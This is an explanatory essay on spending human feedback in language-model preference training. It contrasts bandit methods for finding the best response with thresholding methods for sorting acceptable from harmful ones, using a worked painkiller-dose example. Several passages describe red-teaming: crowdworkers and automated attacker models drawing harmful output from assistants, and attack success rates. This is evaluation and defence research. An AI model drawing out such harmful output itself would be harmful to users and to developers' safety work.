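# Finding the best response and mapping the harmful ones: how feedback should be spent

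## What does it mean to find the best response and to map the worst ones?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers shape its behaviour partly through feedback from people, or AI systems standing in for them, who read and judge candidate responses. Each judgement takes time or money, so developers can collect only a limited number. To build a good assistant, they need judgements that help them find the response people like most. For safety, they also need to learn which responses are harmful and which prompts produce them. These aims can conflict, because more feedback on a response already known to be bad does little to help find the best one.

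### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on human-written examples of good answers. They rarely stop there because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, good examples are expensive, and qualities such as harmlessness or tone can seldom be reduced to one correct answer. Comparing two responses is much easier than writing an ideal one.

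Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a current source, and the rater prefers that answer.

Developers can't have people judge every response that a model tries out in training. The usual solution is a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and produces a score. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with the choices raters made between responses. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives two reasons for this arrangement: it saves human labour, and comparisons cope with the inconsistency that arises when people assign scores directly.

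A formula called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model connects scores to picks. If two responses to one prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(a rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response with a one-point lead is preferred about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes none of the predictions. Comparisons therefore show which response is better, and by how much, but not whether either is any good. This is a difficulty for safety, because whether a response is harmful depends on how bad it is, not on how it ranks against another.

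In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. The term "preference training" covers both approaches.

### Refusal and red-teaming

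A model can also decline to answer. Refusals used to be easy to spot. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, 72% of them identical, built on the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary the wording and give reasons, so labelling a response as a refusal now takes some judgement. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades, from full refusal to full compliance, and sorts its requests into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A model's refusal boundary lies somewhere along such a scale, between the prompts it answers and those it declines. Over-refusal means declining a request that deserved an answer.

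Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. The term comes from military war games, by way of computer security. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers talked to AI assistants and tried to draw harmful statements out of them. At each turn the worker compared two responses, as in ordinary preference feedback, but picked the more harmful one. Showing two responses doubled the chance of catching something harmful, and the workers' choices also became training data for a model that scores harmlessness.

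Much of this work is now automatic. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes the basic set-up, in which one model writes the attacks, the target model responds, and an evaluator decides whether each attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that worked.

### The bandit model

The mathematics of allocating feedback began in medicine in the 1930s. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) describe the classic case in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*. A doctor has several treatments for one symptom and does not know how well any of them works. Patients arrive one at a time, and the doctor picks a treatment for each, sees whether the patient recovers, and uses the result to help choose the next patient's treatment.

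In the general version a learner faces K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Arm a has a mean value μₐ that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks an arm and observes one noisy sample from it. If μ* is the highest mean and Xₜ is the sample in round t, the cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*T − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T],

the expected loss from not having chosen the best arm every time. A doctor minds this loss, since each sample is a patient.

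A company testing versions of its website may accept some lost sales during a trial, provided that the trial ends with the right version. Kaufmann and Garivier call this task best-arm identification. The trial may have a fixed budget, in which case the learner tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice, or a fixed confidence, in which case it samples until that chance is low enough. The result is judged by simple regret, which is the value lost by the final recommendation alone.

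Feedback on responses fits this model fairly well. An arm is a type of response, a sample is one rater's verdict, the unknown mean is the share of raters who would accept that type, and the budget is the number of verdicts the developer can pay for. Liu and colleagues note that many methods of preference training make the same simplification, treating prompts as independent of one another and each response as a single choice. The fit is imperfect because raters differ in expertise and values, so the mean depends on whom the developer asks. A language model can also produce an endless variety of responses, which somebody has to group into types to define the arms.

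### One prompt, five types of response

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and a model's answers fall into five types. The figures are invented.

| Type | What the response does | Probability that a rater accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the correct limit and the warnings that matter | 0.90 |
| B | Gives the correct limit and little else | 0.80 |
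| C | Gives the correct limit, buried in a rambling answer | 0.55 |
| D | Gives the correct limit but omits a warning that some users need | 0.45 |
| E | Gives a limit that is dangerously high | 0.10 |

A type counts as acceptable if its probability is above 0.5, so A, B and C pass and D and E fail. The learner doesn't know these probabilities. It has 10,000 ratings, and for each one a single rater accepts or rejects a single response. Raters have to judge responses individually because comparisons reveal only differences, so they could rank the five types but not show which are above 0.5.

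Single verdicts are noisy. Type C has a true acceptance rate of 0.55, but if 100 raters judge it, there is about a one in seven chance that fewer than half will accept it.

Each rating used on E instead of A loses 0.80 of an accepted response on average. A learner that gave every type 2,000 ratings would collect about 5,600 acceptances. Choosing A every time would collect 9,000, so the learner's cumulative regret would be 3,400. Its simple regret would still be zero if it ended by recommending A, and 0.10 if it recommended B.

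An acceptance rate does not measure how harmful responses are. Raters may reject one response because it is useless and another because it could put someone in hospital, and both rejections count the same.

### Four meanings of "mapping the worst"

Finding the best response is one task, but "mapping the worst" can refer to at least four different tasks, and people who use the phrase do not always say which one they mean.

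Mapping the worst responses can mean sorting every response against a threshold. In *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016) compare finding the top options to a contest and sorting by threshold to an exam, where any number of candidates can pass and each only has to be placed above or below the pass mark. The problem is called a thresholding bandit when the list of options is finite. Level-set estimation is the broader term, which also covers continuous spaces. In the example, C and D are the hardest to sort because each is 0.05 from the threshold, so they need most of the ratings.

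Or it can mean finding the single worst case, which here is E. Mathematically, this is best-arm identification with the goal reversed, so the ratings are concentrated at the bottom. In a large space, it becomes a guided search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers do this for self-driving cars and aircraft. They define a score that falls as the system gets closer to failure, such as the distance by which two vehicles miss each other, and look for the conditions that make it lowest. "Worst" needs a definition first, since the most severe failure and the most likely one are often different events. Such searches also tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance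 Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out.

To estimate how often harm occurs, a tester needs to know how often the model produces each type of response, which the table does not show. Suppose the shares for A to E are 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Then 4% of responses are of an unacceptable type. To measure that figure, a tester cannot just look for interesting cases, but has to sample responses in the proportions in which the model produces them, or correct for sampling differently. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an observed harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the method of drawing out responses, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling plan, and that changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

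How often a model fails is easy to confuse with whether anyone can make it fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two answers can differ. It examines a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each prompt and its rival had one. If a harmful response comes up 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Both figures are correct, and both are called the "attack success rate".

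The remaining task is to list the distinct kinds of failure. D omits something and E gives a false number, so a repair for one may not help the other. An example of an unknown kind of failure is very valuable for this list, whereas a hundredth example of E adds nothing. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the work as a search through the space of possible prompts, and they cared about attack success, coverage (the share of the space that a search has tested) and diversity. Several warned that a search can accumulate prompts that differ by only a few words. The other two saw the work as classification, with success measured against labels fixed in advance. The list also depends on who searches for failures. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks and found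 clear thematic clusters among them, but roughly 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that anyone who properly estimates the probability of failure will also find failures and can then identify the most likely one. That seems a good reason to make estimating frequency the main task for those purposes, but it doesn't cover how severe or varied the failures are. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million responses barely changes the total, so an estimate can be accurate even if no one has seen that failure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that red-teaming exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears. Such exercises prove that a failure exists without measuring how often it happens.

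### A map of responses and a map of prompts

"Harmful region" has two meanings as well. It can be the set of responses that raters judge unacceptable, or the set of prompts that lead a given model to produce them. For a model M and a prompt x, the two are related by

F_M(x) = Σ π_M(y | x) · h(x, y),

where the sum runs over the types of response y. The term h(x, y) is 1 if the type is unacceptable and 0 if not. It records human judgement, and the model does not appear in it. The term π_M(y | x) is the probability that the model produces that type. Their combination, F_M(x), is the share of harmful responses at that prompt, and it belongs to one particular model.

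If the developer retrains the painkiller model so that D and E together make up 0.5% of its answers, the failure share drops from 4% to 0.5%, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed. The 10,000 ratings are still useful. To find the new share, the developer only has to sample the new model's answers and sort them into the five types.

This works as long as the new model keeps producing the old types of response, which it may not do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the harder a developer optimises, the more the model may produce responses unlike any that raters have labelled. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a commercial chat system, preference labels lasted much better than the reward models' predictions about responses that nobody had labelled yet. Labels from different periods stayed consistent, so the team could keep accumulating them. But the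 reward models predicted only about 55–60% of preferences in later batches of ordinary chat data, where chance is 50%. One of them reached 74% on a batch that was included in its training.

A map over responses can also become outdated for other reasons, such as a change in the facts. "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to the question about South Africa's president until February 2018. Whoever makes the map also has to state whose judgement it records, because evaluators apply different standards of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines this problem across human instructions, classifiers and moderation schemes.

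A map over prompts goes out of date much faster. When Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of model at three sizes, larger models were harder to attack if they had preference training, but the other three kinds showed no such trend. Newer versions are not reliably safer across all harms either. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), robustness rose for some categories of harm and fell for others. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to measure again. The old prompts are still a sensible place to start, and *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, recommends saving past failures and retesting them whenever the model changes.

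## Why does the search for the best response leave bad ones unmeasured?

A learner has to try a bad option a few times to find out that it is bad. After that, every further sample of it adds to the cumulative regret. Grouping the regret by arm shows where the losses come from:

R(T) = Σ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

Here Δₐ is the gap between the mean of arm a and the mean of the best arm, and Nₐ(T) is the number of samples that arm a receives in T rounds. The best arm has a gap of zero, so sampling it adds no regret. Regret stays low only if all the other arms receive few samples. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how few samples those arms can receive.

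### The least a learner can spend on a bad option

Their answer depends on how quickly samples can tell two options apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. For options that raters either accept or reject, with acceptance rates p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two rates are equal, and it grows as they move apart. Each rating of an option whose true rate is p adds KL(p, q), on average, to the evidence that the rate is p rather than q.

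In the painkiller example, type D omits a warning and has an acceptance rate of 0.45. In a second, hypothetical world, the only difference is that D's rate is slightly above 0.90, so D is the best type. The other four types behave identically in both worlds, so the learner can distinguish the worlds only from ratings of D. Yet a good learner has to do well in both, choosing D rarely in the first and nearly always in the second.

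Suppose the learner stops choosing D after n ratings. The same poor ratings could occur by bad luck in the second world, where they are about e^(−n·KL(0.45, 0.90)) times as likely. The learner would then lose a little in almost every remaining round, so its expected loss in the second world is roughly proportional to T·e^(−n·KL(0.45, 0.90)). If n is only half of log T / KL(0.45, 0.90), this loss grows like the square root of T. To keep the loss from growing as any power of T, the learner needs at least about log T / KL(0.45, 0.90) ratings of D.

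Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, turn this argument into a three-step proof for accept-or-reject arms. The result is that, as T grows,

E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ log T / KL(μₐ, μ*), approximately,

for every arm a that is not the best. The bound applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. Without that condition, a learner that always chose A would be a counterexample, with zero regret here and terrible results wherever A was not the best.

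Kaufmann and Garivier give a shorter proof, based on an inequality that also governs best-arm identification. Let λ be the means in the imagined world, and take any event that depends only on what the learner has seen. Then

Σ E[Nₐ] · KL(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ KL(P(event), P′(event)),

where P is the event's probability in the real world and P′ its probability in the imagined one. In words, a learner can behave differently in two worlds only if it has collected enough evidence to tell them apart. For the Lai–Robbins bound, the event is that D receives fewer than T/2 ratings. This is almost certain in the real world and very unlikely in the imagined one, so the right-hand side grows like log T. Only D differs between the two worlds, so only D's term remains on the left.

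Some algorithms, including KL-UCB, reach this minimum. KL-UCB computes a ceiling for each arm, which is the highest mean that is still plausible given the arm's samples, and always samples the arm with the highest ceiling. The ceiling of an unsampled arm rises slowly, because the standard of plausibility loosens with the logarithm of time. The algorithm therefore keeps returning to D, but at longer and longer intervals.

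### Fifteen ratings for type D

With 10,000 ratings, log T is 9.21. For D, KL(0.45, 0.90) is 0.626, so D gets about 9.21 / 0.626, or 15, ratings. The same calculation gives about 207 ratings for B, 23 for C and 5 for E, and the other 9,750 go to A. Cumulative regret is about 40 lost acceptances, compared with 3,400 if the learner rated all five types equally often.

Fifteen ratings are enough to show that D is worse than A, but not whether D is acceptable. The standard error on D's rate is about 0.13, while D is only 0.05 below the acceptability line of 0.5. More than a third of the time, at least 8 of the 15 raters would accept D, so it would appear to pass. Type C is just above the line and should pass, but with 23 ratings it would appear to fail almost as often.

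E receives the fewest ratings of all, but five are usually enough to place it below the line because it is so far below. Those five ratings give little information about how far below it is. Raters would reject all five of E's responses about 59% of the time, but they would also reject all five from a type with an acceptance rate of 0.45 about 5% of the time.

A larger budget barely helps, because the number of ratings D gets grows only with the logarithm of the budget. With a million ratings in total, D would get about 22. Putting D two standard errors below the line takes roughly 400, and under the Lai–Robbins formula D would get that many only if the total budget were about 10^108.

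These figures indicate scale and don't predict how a particular algorithm would perform. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that practitioners often misread the bound as a floor on regret at every budget. It holds only in the limit, when the budget is so large that any reasonable learner has already found the best arm, and experiments with smaller budgets often show much lower regret. Every learner's regret also grows at a steady rate early on, and with a very large number of arms, that early phase may be the only one observed. Still, a learner aiming only for low regret would have no reason to give D the hundreds of ratings it needs.

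### Medical trials and cosmetics tests

This allocation makes sense if a bad sample does damage. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial with cosmetics testing. In a trial for a severe disease, every bad sample harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing face cream formulas measures how well each one moisturizes skin before putting one on sale. The company cares about the quality of the product it sells, so it should minimize simple regret.

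Their own starting point was computer Go. A Go program has a fixed amount of computing time to simulate continuations before it picks a move. Simulating a bad move takes as long as simulating a good one, and it can't lose the game because the move isn't actually played. Programs of the time still chose which moves to simulate using methods designed to keep cumulative regret low.

Training a language model on paid ratings is much more like the cream or the Go program than the medical trial. If a model generates a dangerously high painkiller dose and a rater rejects it, no patient has taken the dose, and the rating costs the developer the same as one for a good response. The comparison does not hold when the feedback comes from people using a live product, since they may act on what they read. It also leaves out the strain on raters who read disturbing material all day. But for most feedback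 collected before release, cumulative regret penalizes the learner for a harm that does not occur.

It might seem that low regret would at least be a good way to find the best response. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the long run, it gets in the way. Suppose a learner guarantees that its cumulative regret after n rounds stays below some constant times a function ε(n), whatever the acceptance rates. Then take any set of at least three accept-or-reject arms whose rates are all different and all below 1. For some ordering of those arms and some constant c,

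expected simple regret after n rounds ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−c·ε(n)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and another. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this minimum simple regret. The ordering matters because a learner that always recommends the first arm on its list will sometimes be right by luck.

The proof relies on an unlucky run in which raters reject every response they see of both the best type and the worst. The learner then cannot tell the two types apart. Swapping their labels shows that any recommendation rule must miss the best type at least half the time, averaged over the two labellings. The chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with the number of ratings the two types receive. In the painkiller example, three raters in a row reject type A once in a thousand times, and ten in a row once in ten billion. A low-regret learner collects few ratings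 of types that look bad, so if bad luck makes the best type look bad, there are few further ratings to correct the error.

For a learner with the lowest possible regret, ε(n) is log n, and its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Equal sampling eventually does much better because its simple regret falls exponentially. Bubeck and colleagues note that this result is about large n. At moderate budgets, especially with many arms, equal sampling gives each arm too few samples, and in their simulations with 20 arms a low-regret method found better arms. In the painkiller example, either approach would almost certainly name A after 10,000 ratings. The practical lesson is therefore only that a developer has no reason to ration bad samples so severely when they do little harm.

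### Best-arm identification

Best-arm identification removes the penalty on bad samples and asks only that the learner name the best arm. Garivier and Kaufmann, in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), worked out how many samples this takes if the chance of a wrong answer must be at most δ. If τ is the number of samples the learner takes before it stops, then

E[τ] ≥ T* · KL(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T* = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ · KL(μₐ, λₐ).

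Here w is a way of dividing the samples among the arms, and λ ranges over the worlds in which some other arm is best. For small δ, KL(δ, 1 − δ) is close to log(1/δ). The bound follows from Kaufmann and Garivier's inequality, applied to the event that the learner names an arm that isn't best in the real world. This event has probability at most δ in the real world, but at least 1 − δ in any world where another arm is best, because the learner must name that arm with at least that probability. The learner must therefore collect enough evidence to rule out every such world, and the best division of samples makes the hardest one as easy as possible to rule out.

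In the painkiller example, the hardest worlds to exclude are those in which A and B both have rates of about 0.85, with B just ahead. The best division gives A about 50% of the ratings, B 45%, C 2.5%, D 1.6% and E 0.6%. T* is about 105, so naming A with 95% confidence takes at least 278 ratings on average. Equal sampling would need about 2.4 times as many.

The learner does not know the true rates, so it cannot calculate these shares in advance. Track-and-Stop, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, estimates them as it goes:

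1. It calculates the ideal shares as if the current estimates of the means were correct.
2. It samples the arm that is furthest behind its share. If any arm has fewer than about √t samples after t rounds, it samples that arm first, in case an early estimate was badly wrong.
3. It compares how well the data fit the current estimates with how well they fit the closest world in which another arm is best. When the logarithm of that ratio exceeds log(2(K − 1)t/δ), it stops and names the arm with the highest observed mean.

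As δ approaches zero, the number of samples that Track-and-Stop uses matches the lower bound, but at everyday values of δ it needs more. In the example, with δ = 0.05, the stopping rule would end the search after roughly 1,300 ratings. About 33 of those would go to D, mostly because of the √t rule. The remaining 8,700 ratings aren't needed to find the best response.

All of this assumes that the learner can choose when to stop. For a learner with a fixed budget, Garivier and Kaufmann offered only a conjecture, and *Open Problem* (2023) lists the optimal fixed-budget method as unsolved. A common rule of thumb for dividing a budget, taken from the fixed-confidence theory, gives each arm samples in proportion to 1/Δₐ², using the gap to the second-best arm for the best arm. The gap is squared because the error in an estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting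 a gap half as large takes four times as many. For arms with normally distributed noise of equal variance, Kaufmann and Garivier report that a sum of these inverse squares gives T* to within a factor of two.

The table compares this rule with the low-regret allocation.

| Type | Acceptance rate | Ratings for lowest regret | Standard error | Ratings for naming the best | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
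| A | 0.90 | 9,750 | 0.003 | 4,658 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.80 | 207 | 0.028 | 4,658 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.55 | 23 | 0.10 | 380 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.45 | 15 | 0.13 | 230 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 0.13 | 73 | 0.04 |

D now has about 15 times as many ratings, and cumulative regret has risen from about 40 to about 760. D would still end up on the wrong side of the line about 6% of the time, which is a big improvement but comes from having ratings to spare. A and B get 93% of the budget, although a few dozen ratings each would show that both are acceptable. The other three types share the rest.

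The calculation does not use the acceptability threshold of 0.5. If the developer raised the threshold to 0.85, the allocation would stay the same, and it would happen to be very good, since A and B would then be the two types closest to the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, most of the ratings should go to C and D instead.

### Combining low regret with identification

Some developers, such as a company testing two versions of its website on paying customers, want to find the better option while keeping regret low during the test. The simplest plan is to show both versions equally often until the winner is clear, then use only the winner. Kaufmann and Garivier report that, for two options with normally distributed noise, this plan has at least twice the regret of the best low-regret method.

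Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, present an algorithm, UCB_α, whose parameter α sets the balance between the two aims. It keeps a narrow and a wide margin of error around each arm's estimated mean, the wide one being α times the narrow one. It always samples the arm whose wide margin reaches highest, and it stops when the narrow margins no longer overlap. This sampling rule keeps the wide margins overlapping, but if α is greater than 1 the narrow ones eventually separate. Until then, with two arms, the better one receives at most about ((α + 1)/(α − 1))² times as many samples as the worse, which is 9 times as many at α = 2 and 441 times as many at α = 1.1.

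If σ² is the variance of the noise and Δ the gap between the two arms, the main terms of their guarantees are

regret ≤ (8σ²/Δ) · c(α) · log(1/δ),

decision time ≤ ((α² + 1)/(α − 1)²) · (16σ²/Δ²) · c(α) · log(1/δ).

The factor c(α) is 1 at α = 1, 2.25 at α = 2, and approaches 4 as α grows. At α = 1 the algorithm has the lowest regret but no guarantee that it will ever decide. With a very large α it samples both arms equally and decides much sooner, but with up to four times the regret. These are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves prove that any trade-off is unavoidable.

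For a fixed budget, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, supply such a proof. Their example is a company with ten candidate vaccines and 1,000 tests, which wants to find the most effective vaccine while protecting the volunteers. Consider all problems with L arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and gaps of at least Δ. If an algorithm's chance of naming the wrong arm is at most e^(−φ)/4 on every one of them, then on at least one its regret is

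R(T) ≥ φ · (L − 1)/(8Δ), or arbitrarily close to it.

The chance of error can fall exponentially with the budget T only if φ, and with it the regret, grows in proportion to T. If regret grows only as log T, the chance of error falls no faster than a power of T. No single setting of an algorithm is therefore best for both error and regret. With five arms, gaps of at least 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million, however, the minimum regret on the hardest problem is only about 62, though an actual algorithm may lose more. Zhong and colleagues also built an algorithm with one adjustable parameter that comes close to the limit for either aim, depending on the setting.

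Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, treat the case where the learner chooses when to stop. It must name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ, and it tries to keep its regret low until then. As δ approaches zero, the lowest possible regret is

log(1/δ) · Σ Δₐ / KL(μₐ, μ*),

summed over all the arms except the best. The constant is the same one that Lai and Robbins found, although the task is different. What the learner gives up is time. Yang and colleagues prove that any algorithm achieving this regret needs a number of samples that grows faster than log(1/δ), whereas Track-and-Stop needs only a multiple of log(1/δ).

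The extra samples go to the best arm. Each lesser arm receives about log(1/δ) / KL(μₐ, μ*) samples, which would be just enough to rule it out if the best arm's mean were already known exactly. Because that mean is not known, the learner has to sample the best arm repeatedly until the remaining uncertainty about the mean hardly matters. These samples add nothing to the regret. Double KL-UCB, the algorithm Yang and colleagues propose, achieves the minimum regret and needs only slightly more samples than the theorem requires.

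They also show how much regret pure identification can cause. For two arms with acceptance rates of 0.99 and 0.01, the fastest way to tell them apart is to sample both equally, which incurs about 3.5 times the minimum regret. That ratio grows without limit as the rates approach 1 and 0.

This compromise changes nothing for type D. If the learner must name the best type with an error probability of one in 10,000, the formula still gives the four lesser types 207, 23, 15 and 5 ratings, and every additional rating goes to A.

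*Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023) goes further by having the learner commit to one arm partway through and never sample the others again. It considers learners that achieve the lowest possible regret over T rounds and pick the wrong arm with a probability of order 1/T. Such a learner can commit after a number of rounds proportional to log T if it knows in advance that the smallest gap exceeds some value. Without that knowledge, the paper's method takes on the order of (log T)² rounds. The method commits once one arm has slightly more than log T times as many samples as each of the others, a ratio of a little over nine for 10,000 ratings.

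In Zhang and Ying's experiments, committing early cut regret by more than 20% compared with a standard algorithm that keeps exploring. They call the extra exploration unnecessary and potentially harmful, which is right for their purpose. But those occasional returns to bad options were the only source of new information about whether D is acceptable.

The trade-off is sharper when the aim is to learn about the arms themselves. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies learners that choose several arms at once, and describes low regret and inference about the arms as "inherently misaligned", because better inference takes more exploration. Sorting responses into acceptable and harmful is this kind of inference, and it needs precise estimates for arms that a search for the best response has already ruled out.

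## What does it take to draw the line between acceptable and harmful?

To sort the five types of painkiller answer, a developer has to learn whether each one is above or below 0.5. How a type compares with the best one no longer matters. A, at 0.90, and E, at 0.10, are equally easy to sort because both are 0.40 from the line.

### The thresholding bandit

Call the threshold τ, and let dₐ = |μₐ − τ| be the distance of arm a from it. If a learner collects n yes-or-no verdicts on an arm, the chance that the observed rate lands on the wrong side of τ is at most e^(−2n·dₐ²). The arm with the smallest n·dₐ² is the weak point, so a sensible learner keeps that product equal across all the arms. With a budget of T samples, arm a should get

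nₐ = (T / H) · (1 / dₐ²), where H = Σ 1/dₐ².

Locatelli and colleagues call H the complexity of the problem. Under this rule, n·dₐ² equals T/H for every arm, so the chance of any mistake falls roughly like e^(−T/H). The shares follow the same inverse-square pattern as the rule of thumb for naming the best arm, but use the distance to the threshold instead of the gap between arms, so arms near the threshold get most of the budget. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025), which studies feedback that arrives in batches, uses a formula that gives the same shares.

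No learner can do much better. Locatelli and colleagues prove this for a learner that already knows how far each arm is from the threshold and lacks only the side. They take one problem in which all K arms lie above the line, and K others in which a single arm has moved to the same distance below it. If the noise is normal with variance 1, any learner has, on at least one of these problems, an error probability of at least

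exp(−3T/H − 4 log(12(log T + 1)K)).

Their own algorithm, APT (short for "Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding"), has an error probability of at most

exp(−T/(64R²H) + 2 log((log T + 1)K)),

where R measures the spread of the noise and is 1/2 for yes-or-no verdicts. Both expressions shrink exponentially in T/H, and in that sense they match.

The constants are far apart, though. In the painkiller example H is about 824, and with 10,000 ratings the upper bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. It drops below 5% only at about 150,000 ratings. Calculating the chance of error directly gives a much lower figure. If the developer knew the distances and divided 1,000 ratings by the rule, the chance of misplacing any of the five types would be about 4%. Rating all five equally often would make it about 15%.

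The developer doesn't know the distances, so APT estimates them as it goes:

1. It samples every arm once.
2. For each arm, it computes the distance between the observed mean and the threshold, and adds a small tolerance ε.
3. It multiplies that distance by the square root of the number of samples the arm has had.
4. It samples the arm with the smallest result, then returns to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, it reports every arm whose observed mean is at or above the threshold.

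Suppose that raters have accepted 43 of 100 responses of type D, 8 of 9 of type A and none of 4 of type E. With no tolerance, the products are 10 × 0.07 = 0.70 for D, 3 × 0.39 = 1.17 for A and 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 for E. D has the smallest product, so it gets the next rating even though it already has far more ratings than the others. The algorithm doesn't need the budget, the noise level or H as inputs, so a developer can stop it at any time and use the result. In Locatelli and colleagues' simulations with ten arms and 500 samples, only methods given the true value of H beat it.

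### Three ways to spend 10,000 ratings

The table puts the ideal allocation for sorting beside the two from the search for the best response.

| Type | Acceptance rate | Distance from 0.5 | Ratings for lowest regret | Ratings for naming the best | Ratings for sorting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 9,750 | 4,658 | 76 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 207 | 4,658 | 135 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 23 | 380 | 4,857 |
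| D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 15 | 230 | 4,857 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | 73 | 76 |
| Cumulative regret | | | about 40 | about 760 | about 3,960 |
| Chance of misplacing D | | | 35% | 6% | under one in a billion |

When the aim is to sort response types into acceptable and harmful, 97% of the ratings go to C and D. E, which gives a dangerously high dose, gets 76 ratings, about as many as when the aim is to name the best type. A developer who wants to map the harmful responses should spend most of the budget near the boundary between acceptable and harmful, rather than on the most harmful responses. Once a few dozen raters have rejected nearly every response of type E, another rejection doesn't change how E is classified.

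Sorting also has the highest cumulative regret of the three, higher even than the 3,400 from rating every type equally. This is a serious problem only if the feedback comes from real users, most of whom would receive answers that about half of raters reject. *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026) points to safe Bayesian optimisation, a related family of methods, for such cases. These methods sample only options that are very likely to be above the threshold, which protects users but leaves the developer to infer what lies on the harmful side.

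Little is lost here on the other aim, finding the best response. With 76 ratings of A and 135 of B, the developer would mistake B for the best type about 2% of the time.

### A type that sits on the line

The rule goes wrong if one type's acceptance rate is almost exactly at the threshold. Suppose we add a type F with an acceptance rate of 0.501. Its distance from the threshold is 0.001, so it adds a million to H, and the rule gives it 9,992 of the 10,000 ratings, leaving eight for the other five types. F still can't be sorted reliably, because the standard error on its rate is five times its distance from the threshold.

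The tolerance ε in APT is meant to prevent this. With ε = 0.02, F gets about 8,400 ratings and C and D get about 760 each, enough to place each of them correctly more than 99% of the time. But Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, point out that the right tolerance depends on the budget and on the arms' unknown distances from the threshold. A large ε keeps hard arms from using up a small budget, but it also prevents the learner from finding which side of the threshold those arms fall on when the budget is ample.

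Tao and colleagues change the objective instead. Locatelli and colleagues count a run as a failure if the learner misplaces even one arm (outside the tolerance), so a hopeless arm such as F makes every learner a near-certain failure. Tao and colleagues count the expected number of misplaced arms. If the distances were known, the learner would minimize

Σ e^(−2nₐ·dₐ²).

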